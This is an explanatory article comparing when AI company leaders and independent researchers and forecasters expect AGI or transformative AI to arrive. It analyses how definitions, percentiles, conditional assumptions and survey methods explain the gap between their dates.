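# AI executives and independent assessors on when transformative AI will arrive: how far apart they are, and why

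## What is being forecast, and how a gap between forecasts is measured

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Company heads, academic researchers, hobbyist and professional forecasters, and government advisers all produce them, and officials and investors use them to plan. Company heads tend to give the earliest dates. Most other groups give later dates and wider ranges, although some independent forecasters now give dates close to the companies' own.

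Two statements from 2026 show the spread. In September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters he personally believed his company had already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. He left users to decide whether the new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In October Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI, which he defines as the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. He gave no probability for that date in the reported remarks (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

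The third figure is much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The median AI expert on the institute's panel put the 50% date for AGI at 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

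At face value, Hassabis's forecast and the panel's are a little over twenty years apart. It is harder to say how much of that gap is disagreement about AI, because the two forecasts differ in nearly every way that forecasts can.

### Four names for the event

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition refers only to effects, a system with every human ability would not qualify if it were little used.

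*AGI* has no settled definition, so a forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the term. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Other definitions in Sarma and colleagues' list require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, or the ability to pursue complex goals without human direction. At the September briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), a description that no forecast can be scored against.

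*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is a term from the surveys of AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has polled people who publish at the main AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, explains that HLMI was intended to capture what people meant by "human-level AI" or "general AI". This is why HLMI forecasts are so often used as AGI forecasts.

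*Full automation of labour* (FAOL) is the same project's term for the point when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

AGI, HLMI and FAOL are listed here roughly from least to most demanding. Most definitions of AGI require most cognitive work, while HLMI requires every task, including manual ones, and FAOL requires whole occupations. In theory, the step from HLMI to FAOL is tiny or absent because occupations are just bundles of tasks, as *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out. But the combined 50% dates from the researchers who answered in October 2023 were 69 years apart, at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

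Transformative AI has no fixed place on this ladder. It would usually come after AGI, because it requires people to adopt the technology. But AI that automated scientific research and little else might bring it about well before machines could do every task.

The same label can also refer to different events. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI" among people who took part in its 2025 forecasting exercise. It uses the term to mean *human-level* machine intelligence, AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes robotics and physical work such as plumbing. Sarma and colleagues use HLMI in one place to mean machines that outperform people at every task, and in another, following an older survey, to mean machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. "HLMI by 2030" and "HLMI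 by 2047" are therefore forecasts of different events, made by different groups of people.

### Forecasts as distributions

Almost everyone who has thought about when AGI will arrive spreads their probability over many years instead of settling on one. This spread can be drawn as a curve that starts near zero today and rises, where the height at any year is the chance that AGI has arrived by then.

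The 25th percentile is the year at which the curve crosses 25%, and the median is the year at which it crosses 50%. The mode is the single most likely date, where the curve climbs fastest. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability, so a modest chance of a very late arrival makes it later. A forecast that allows for the event never happening has no finite mean, but it still has a median if the event is more likely than not to happen eventually.

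People who quote forecasts often use "mean" and "median" loosely. For example, 80,000 Hours, in a generally careful review, calls the 2020 forecast of the prediction platform Metaculus a "mean" of 50 years in a caption and a "median" of 50 years in the text.

Surveys build the curve from a few answers per person. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of its HLMI respondents for the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with a long right tail) to each person's three points and averaged the 1,714 curves. The 2047 date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports its panellists' median answer.

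These procedures can turn the same answers into different dates. A few people who are certain of an early arrival raise the early part of an averaged curve, but their certainty doesn't change the median answer. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining involve judgement calls.

### One belief, four dates

Suppose that a forecaster in December 2026 thinks the time left until AGI follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. This is a convenient shape for a waiting time, because it rules out negative values and allows for a long delay. Let the median be 6 years and let sigma, the spread of the logarithm, be 1. The other summaries follow from standard formulas:

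- mode = 6 × e^(−σ²) = 6 × 0.368
- 25th percentile = 6 × e^(−0.674σ) = 6 × 0.509
- mean = 6 × e^(σ²/2) = 6 × 1.649

| Summary | Years from December 2026 | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.2 | early 2029 | 16% |
| 25th percentile | 3.1 | end of 2029 | 25% |
| Median | 6.0 | end of 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 9.9 | late 2036 | 69% |

The forecaster could honestly answer the question "when do you expect AGI?" with any row. If one journalist reported the mode and another the mean, they would publish dates more than seven years apart from the same forecast. The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because the forecaster thinks AGI probably won't have arrived by the date they consider most likely.

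The rows differ more when the forecaster is more uncertain. With the same median but a sigma of 0.5, the mode is 4.7 years and the mean is 6.8, so the choice of summary matters much less. The choice matters most when beliefs are wide, as beliefs about AGI tend to be.

### What a fair comparison needs

Two forecasts are comparable when they concern the same event, use the same percentile and were made in the same month. Published comparisons rarely meet all three conditions. 80,000 Hours compares several groups at the 25% date: 2026 for AI company leaders (January 2025), about 2032 for published AI researchers (2023) and 2047 for superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments on short-range political and economic questions (2022). These dates use the same percentile but not the same event. The researchers answered about HLMI and the superforecasters about a four-part definition that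 includes robotics, while 80,000 Hours marks the leaders' definition as unclear. The superforecasters also answered before ChatGPT came out.

Forecasts can also refer to different stages of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. Electricity raised productivity across US manufacturing only two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI could be much shorter, but there is no reason to assume it is zero.

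The Forecasting Research Institute's question falls between these stages. It requires a system to be commercially available, so a model that existed only inside a laboratory wouldn't count. Strictly, it also requires more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which adds the time it takes to convince them.

Forecasts should be compared at the same percentile, but executives seldom state one. If Hassabis's two to three years is his most likely date, the matching figure for the expert panel is its mode, not its median of 2050. The panel's conditional dates were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A lognormal curve that roughly fits them has a sigma of about 0.8 and peaks around 2038, which makes the gap about ten years. If he meant his median, the gap is a little over twenty years.

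The gap between the forecast dates for two events depends on the percentile used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037, ten years apart. The dates for a 50% chance are 69 years apart.

Forecasts that AI "could arrive as early as" a certain year often cause confusion because they don't give a median date. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", a line that Sarma and colleagues quote. This commits him only to a chance worth mentioning by 2026. The forecaster in the worked example reaches a 10% chance of AGI in August 2028 and has a median at the end of 2032, but could truthfully say that AGI might come as early as 2028. The researchers in the 2023 survey had a 10%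 date of 2027 for human-level AI, so a headline that they thought it "could come as early as 2027" would have been accurate, even though their median was twenty years later.

In its March 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The word "will" implies at least a 50% chance that they arrive by early 2027.

Conditional forecasts also need a correction. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years. This is approximate, because the product of two group medians may not match any expert's actual beliefs. The correction widens the gap between the panel and the executives, which is the opposite effect to the correction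 for the mode.

Forecasts are best compared when they were made in the same month. AI Impacts' 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, so a figure from 2023 is weak evidence of what the same people would answer now. The expert panel's figures are much more recent, but they still predate Hassabis's remark by about five months, and GPT-6 Astra came out in between. Relative dates are also a problem, because "in three years" means a later year each time someone repeats it.

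### What might explain the rest

Three things could explain any gap that remains after these corrections. The first is *definitions*, since executives may be predicting an easier or earlier event than independent groups are. The second is *incentives*, since a company that says AGI is near may find it easier to raise money, hire people and get governments' attention. The third is *private information* that executives may have about unreleased models and internal progress.

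Who gets asked affects all of these. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to found an AI company, work at one, or forecast AI on a website. 80,000 Hours suspects such selection among both company leaders and Metaculus forecasters, who seem to be unusually interested in AI. Two groups could therefore give very different dates even if everyone used one definition, answered sincerely and saw the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training who work in the same place and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

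## What the heads of AI companies have said, and where they disagree

Company heads mostly forecast AGI in interviews, keynotes and posts on X, where nobody makes them define AGI or say how likely it is to arrive by the date they give. News outlets then repeat the forecasts, often without the hedges, so the exact wording matters.

### Amodei and "powerful AI"

Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. Jessica Taylor's yearly collection of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, quotes the definition from Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the US government. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines. It could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on its own through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. Anthropic forecast that AI meeting this definition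 would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

Amodei's remarks from 2025 vary. At Davos in January he said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In another remark that year, which Taylor collected, he was less definite and allowed about a year more, calling very similar systems "quite likely" in the next two to three years, which means 2027 or 2028.

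Between October 2024 and January 2025, the date he gave hardly changed, but he seems to have become more confident in it, as he went from saying "could" to saying "will".

The predicted events also differ slightly. "Almost all things" covers a wider range of tasks than the Nobel standard, which sets a higher bar for intellectual work. Anthropic's prediction is easier to check, and the period it gives has already begun and ends in early 2027.

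### OpenAI's move from AGI to automated research

Early in 2025, Sam Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. "Probably" implies that he put the chance above 50%, so his median was January 2029 or earlier, a more specific estimate than can be inferred from most executives' remarks.

By the autumn he had become impatient with the term "AGI". Asked during a livestream when AGI would happen, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting a number of years. He instead offered a target of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also set a nearer target of a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full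 scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the 2028 system as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects.

These dates may not have been forecasts. Altman called the 2028 date a goal, and a company can sensibly set itself a goal that it has only a 30% chance of meeting. But The Information described the two dates as a "very specific prediction", and TechCrunch used "will" in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

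OpenAI's June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), lists an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. It also states a weaker "internal belief" that by March 2028 OpenAI "may" have AI systems doing a significant fraction of its research in tandem with its own staff. If AI did 40% of the work alongside people, that would arguably fit the belief but fall well short of a fully autonomous researcher. The date has stayed at March 2028 since 2025, but the milestone OpenAI says it believes in is easier to reach than the one many people remember.

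OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) partly restores the stronger version. It reports "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though one that works under human supervision. It also says that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company has met its intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

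Altman repeated the news at the company's developer conference on 29 September. His colleague Tejal Patwardhan added that OpenAI's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help (Constantin 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). An "intern" in this sense still fails at most day-long tasks or needs help with them.

OpenAI has also forecast when AI will make discoveries, without using the term AGI. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong.

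Altman didn't stop talking about AGI, however. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, interviewed him and other OpenAI leaders for *TIME* in August, and outlets in several countries picked up a remark about AGI by the end of 2026. Their versions differ a good deal:

- In ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, a Ukrainian report, Altman says that OpenAI may create an AGI-level system internally by the end of the year.
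- In 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese report, the end of 2026 is simply his date, under a headline about delivering AGI in four months.
- In 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, also Chinese, OpenAI executives expect an internal AGI system before the year is out and describe themselves as 80% of the way there.

The Ukrainian version fits easily with what Altman told Bloomberg, because a system that may exist inside OpenAI in December 2026 could reach the public much later, and saying "may" commits him to very little. If the Chinese versions are accurate, he had brought his date forward by up to two years.

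He does seem to have revised his view of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He told Heath that a year earlier he hadn't thought OpenAI was on a short-term path to it, then added, "Now I think it may happen", but gave no date. Marcus (2026) quotes the remark in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* as an example of a claim that interviewers let pass too easily.

Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, has gone further than Altman, who said that AGI might exist inside the company by the end of the year. Within about three weeks of that statement, in mid-September, Brockman told the venture capital firm a16z that humanity had already entered the age of AGI, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026).

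Altman's latest prediction is about what AI models will be able to do. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that at the start of December he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help discover new science. A model could fit that description and still fail many definitions of AGI, because it could be brilliant at science but unreliable at ordinary office work.

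### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has usually given later dates and set a harder test than Altman or Amodei. In 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away. His test was whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones". He gave the examples of coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) and arriving at relativity from the information Einstein had.

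In June 2026, Demis Hassabis put AGI at around 2030, plus or minus a year. InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quotes him giving this estimate, though its summary gives the margin as one or two years. In an October interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, he forecast AGI in two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

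Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, presents Hassabis's new forecast as a cut from "three to five" years. Much of that cut is due to time passing. Three to five years from 2025 meant 2028 to 2030, and the new forecast means late 2028 to late 2029, so the early end of the range has hardly moved and the late end is about a year sooner. The shift since June is more informative, because the middle of his range moved from 2030 to about spring 2029 in four months.

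In October he called his benchmark the Einstein Test, Kanchwala reports, and he expects AGI to transform scientific research first, especially physics. The test is strict because passing it requires some of the best work any human has done. A system that outperformed good professionals in every office job might still fail it. A system that proved famous conjectures might fail too, because somebody else would have posed them.

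Someone could try a version of the test by training a model only on texts written before 1905 and seeing whether it arrived at special relativity. Success would be very impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1905 than modern models train on.

His definition covers every human cognitive ability, so a system that falls short on even one does not meet it. That makes his forecast arguably as bold as Amodei's, even though his date is about two years later.

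### Musk's successive dates

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given the most dates.

| When he said it | Event | Date | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | around the end of 2025 | 20 months |
| Late 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | about a year |
| 2025 | "Digital superintelligence", smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | under two years |
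| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | AI ahead of humans in all fields | end of 2027, or 2028 | 15 to 27 months |

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, quotes the April 2024 and August 2026 forecasts side by side. He argues that Musk "quietly" pushed the date from 2025 to 2027, and says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. The table mostly supports him, since Musk's date has stayed between one and two years away for more than two years.

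The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the predicted event also changed. The August 2026 forecast excludes physical work, or anything that involves "shaping atoms", but it requires superhuman performance at every digital task, which may be harder than being "smarter" overall than any one person. About three weeks later, the forecast had widened again to include every field and allowed an extra year. Mehta reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that this later comment followed a suggestion by the AI researcher François Chollet that science would depend more and more on computing.

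Musk keeps pushing back his forecast for when AI will surpass a single human, but his forecast for when it will surpass all humans combined has been steadier. In April 2024 he guessed that the total computing power of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, or by 2029. Late that year he said he was "100%" sure that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

In mid-September 2026, an X user asked Musk how close xAI's Grok 4.8 would come to AGI, and he replied that AGI would be Grok 5, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). In the same exchange, he said that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Grok 5 is AGI, his bar for AGI may be only one step above existing models.

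### Leaders who give no date for AGI

Mark Zuckerberg has said little about when AGI will arrive, though people often list him among those who expect it very soon. He has called superintelligence "in sight", and Gizmodo notes that Meta has a division devoted to building it. His dated forecast from 2025 covered only coding at Meta. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for some of the company's AI projects, and he specified that he didn't mean autocomplete.

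Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is one of the more aggressive forecasters. Taylor quotes him in 2025 predicting that AI able to take actions over "infinitely long time horizons" would basically exist by the end of 2026. Gizmodo calls him a "non-believer" because he described the pursuit of superintelligence as "absurd", but that label may be wrong, since someone can think a project absurd and still expect it to succeed. Marc Benioff of Salesforce is a clearer sceptic, and has called the excitement about AGI a kind of "hypnosis".

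Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers train on, thinks the question is badly posed. On an earnings call in late August 2026, he said that AGI has already arrived for many tasks. He added that the industry hasn't agreed what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. He also suggested that Nvidia might soon have about 40,000 human employees and 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones.

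### Disagreements about the bar

Brockman thinks AGI is here, while Hassabis thinks it is two to three years away. Both have seen the same released models, and they may agree about what those models can do. Brockman could accept that GPT-6 Astra would fail the Einstein Test, and Hassabis could accept that it does a great deal of economically valuable work. If so, they disagree only about what a model must be able to do to count as AGI.

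Huang's position is similar. "AGI for many tasks" is nearly a contradiction under Hassabis's definition, which requires generality, but Huang might predict much the same abilities for 2029 as Hassabis does.

A good way to identify this kind of disagreement is to replace AGI with a concrete task and see whether the dates still differ. OpenAI's research goals partly do this, since someone with no view about AGI can still predict whether a system will run a research project without help by March 2028.

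### Disagreements about what is missing

Other leaders disagree about the technology itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in 2025 that AI would be able to learn as well as a human in five to twenty years, or between 2030 and 2045. His forecast is about a specific ability, and the wide range makes sense if that ability requires a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

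Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, thinks the remaining problems are solvable but difficult, and guesses they will take about a decade. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, has argued for years that language models lack a proper model of the physical world and that training on more text won't give them one. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, says that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is still "decades away or longer".

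Altman took almost the opposite view in 2025. He expected the models to improve as fast in the second half of the decade as in the first, and he thought this would be enough for them to make new scientific discoveries. Hassabis is in between. He thinks that important pieces are missing, but that finding them will take only two or three years.

Nvidia tested whether engineering can supply what a model lacks, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% without help. Nvidia then put the same model inside a system called AVO, which added a memory that persists when the model's working context fills up and a supervisor that detects repeated failures and pushes the model towards a different strategy. The score rose to 100% with no change to the model's weights.

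Nvidia's result is decent evidence that memory and supervision help a lot, but much weaker evidence that they let a model learn a truly unfamiliar task. Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, and that a perfect score on those is not a perfect score on the benchmark. Developers can study public games and tune a system to them. If the result did show that software around an existing model can provide much of the ability to learn in a new situation, it would weaken the case for Sutskever's longer dates.

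The two kinds of disagreement are often mixed. Amodei and Sutskever look further apart than any other pair of AI company heads, but Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" doesn't explicitly require learning as well as a human does. A model might reach Nobel level in most disciplines by training on enormous amounts of data and still need far more examples than a person to learn a new skill. In that case both could be right, but if working at that level for weeks at a time requires human-like learning, at least one of them must be wrong.

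### How sure they are

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives the clearest forecast of anyone at the large labs. In 2025 he wrote that there was a 50% chance of AGI in the next three years, so his median date is 2028. Musk has also given a probability, but it was 100%, which allows for no uncertainty, so readers can learn little from it about how he weighs the evidence.

For the rest, the reader has to translate words. "Probably" and "quite likely" mean more than 50%, although nobody can say how much more.

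The claim that OpenAI is 80% of the way to AGI is an estimate of how much of the work is done, not a probability. Nobody has defined the scale, and the last 20% might take longer than everything before it.

A complete forecast takes little more effort. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. He defined AGI as AI that can replace the human in most jobs, weighted by how much power the jobs carry, at a lower cost than the human. Readers could score that forecast in 2029, but they couldn't tell how wrong Hassabis had been if AGI by his definition arrived in 2031.

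### How many leaders expect AGI by 2030

The statements below, most of them recent, show that only some heads of AI companies expect AGI between 2026 and 2030, though people often attribute that forecast to the group as a whole.

| Leader | When | Event | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's Anthropic | March 2025 | powerful AI | late 2026 or early 2027 | "expect" |
| Altman | early 2025 | AGI | by January 2029 | "probably" |
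| Altman | August 2026 | AGI-level system inside OpenAI | end of 2026 | "may", in the most cautious report |
| Musk | September 2026 | AI ahead of humans in all fields | end of 2027, or 2028 | not stated |
| Legg | 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 50% |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 | not stated |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI | already here | personal belief |
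| Huang | August 2026 | AGI "for many tasks" | already here | not stated |
| Zuckerberg | 2025 | superintelligence | no date | "in sight" |
| Sutskever | 2025 | AI that learns as well as a human | 2030 to 2045 | not stated |

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, four of the companies that train the most capable models, share the consensus, though each is forecasting a different event. Zuckerberg is not part of it because he names no year, and 2030 is only the earliest date in Sutskever's range. Brockman and Huang fall outside the consensus on the early side.

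Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample, so it doesn't show how common each view is in the industry. Journalists also have more reason to report an executive who expects AGI in two years than one who expects it in fifteen.

The forecasts of leaders who give dates have moved closer together. In 2025, Musk predicted 2025 or 2026, while the middle of Hassabis's range was about 2029, three or four years later. By October 2026, Musk had moved his forecast to the end of 2027 or 2028, and Hassabis had moved his slightly earlier, to about spring 2029. They are now roughly a year apart, almost entirely because Musk's forecast moved later.

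## Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, everyone in a group answers the same questions about the same events, whereas executives choose which event to forecast and journalists choose which forecasts to print. Researchers are an obvious group to survey because they understand the technology and most don't have to raise money for an AI company.

The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers' 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which people often contrast with the executives' forecasts, comes from the 2023 round.

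### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that her team chooses experts by where they have published, not by reputation. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for who had published at one of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML.

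The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people had less reason to accept or decline because of strong views about risk. The team also announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays participants, typically $50. It tests draft questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer, which shows whether they understand each question as intended.

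Most questions go to only 5% to 50% of respondents, chosen at random. This lets the team ask more questions than any one person would sit through. It also lets them test the effect of wording. If two random groups see different wordings and give different dates, the wording is probably the cause. In one such split, some respondents give years and others give probabilities, and each person keeps the same format throughout. Random assignment is also the main reason that the HLMI date rests on 1,714 answers rather than 2,778, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

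The gamma distribution that AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. The gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years, 65 years earlier than the researcher said. No gamma curve matches all three of these answers. The distortion is worst for people who think HLMI will come either fairly soon or extremely late, which is not an unreasonable view.

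The average of these curves describes the group, but there may be nobody in the group who believes it.

### The dates, and how much researchers disagree

The October 2023 forecasts for HLMI, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, are conditional. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that respondents had to assume that science continues undisrupted, so a researcher who expected a major war to hold AI back was supposed to ignore that possibility. Respondents' true expectations may therefore be somewhat later than the published dates. Executives rarely state this assumption, though many presumably make it.

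Adamczewski reanalysed the answers and prefers to pool the questions about automating all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (full automation of labour). He reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of such automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Experts differed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2048 at 1% or less and another quarter putting it at 60% or more.

The estimates "50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048" come from the same survey. Adamczewski's figure of 20% is lower because researchers gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks, and because he reports the middle respondent's answer instead of an average curve. Both summaries are defensible, but the range from 1% to 60% is arguably more informative than either, since it shows that researchers have no shared view to compare with the executives' views.

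AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the expected dates moved earlier, though not by how much. The 2047 date therefore probably no longer described researchers' views by the end of 2024. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had 1,198 more respondents.

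### Whether scaling will be enough

Other surveys have asked researchers about AGI without asking for a date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 of its members and published the results in March 2025. A majority of 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

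The question was about method, so the three-quarters of researchers who doubted that scaling would produce AGI do not necessarily think AGI is far off. A researcher might answer "unlikely" because she gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI within four years, and think that AGI otherwise needs a discovery, after which it would follow quickly. Her median date for AGI would be about four and a half years away if she put the chance of that discovery at 10% a year, and about 23 years away if she put it at 2%.

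Hassabis, for example, thinks important pieces are missing but still expects AGI in two to three years, so he might well have sided with the majority.

The phrase "current AI approaches" has also become harder to interpret. Nvidia gave Claude Opus 5 a memory and a supervisor, which some researchers would call scaling up a current approach and others would call a new one.

The AAAI result conflicts with Altman's 2025 view that steadily improving existing models would be enough for them to make new scientific discoveries, at least if he thought it would also be enough to reach AGI. The result also helps explain why researchers give such wide ranges, because it is hard to narrow the date to within a few years if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

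In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) asked respondents whether AGI is inevitable, deliberately leaving the term undefined. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Agreeing doesn't imply a date, since someone who expects AGI in the 23rd century could agree. If the UCL and AAAI respondents had been the same people, at least 27% would have thought both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling is unlikely to produce it.

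### The case against asking researchers for dates

O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting surveys, especially the AI Impacts survey. They say that it treats researchers as "possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, when people who can build AI may not be able to predict its future. They also argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they differ. A member of the team made a similar point in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that the value of researchers' views lies "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how the people closest to AI perceive its risks.

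The objection draws on a prediction from earlier work in the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed, who see the results but not the difficulties. The UCL team summarises this as "distance lends enchantment" and thinks its own survey supports it. As its main alternative to forecasting, the team asked researchers an open question about what worries them most and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories.

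In her FAQ, Grace answers much of the criticism that the UCL paper made about five months later. She concedes that researchers' predictions change with the wording of the question, and that they differ so widely that most individuals must be fairly wrong. (If one researcher says 2035 and another says 2105, at least one of them will miss by 35 years or more.) She adds that this doesn't settle whether the group's combined judgement is any good, and recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

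Her main defence is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to regulate quickly is betting on how soon AI will matter, even if nobody writes down a date. When there is no trustworthy model, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also points out that a survey can refute claims about what researchers believe, even if those beliefs are wrong.

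The complaint about hidden diversity applies more to how people quote the survey than to the survey itself. Each respondent gives three points on a curve, which records their own uncertainty, and Adamczewski used the spread between respondents to calculate his range of 1% to 60%. The UCL question about inevitability captures less, because two people who both agree might expect dates a century apart.

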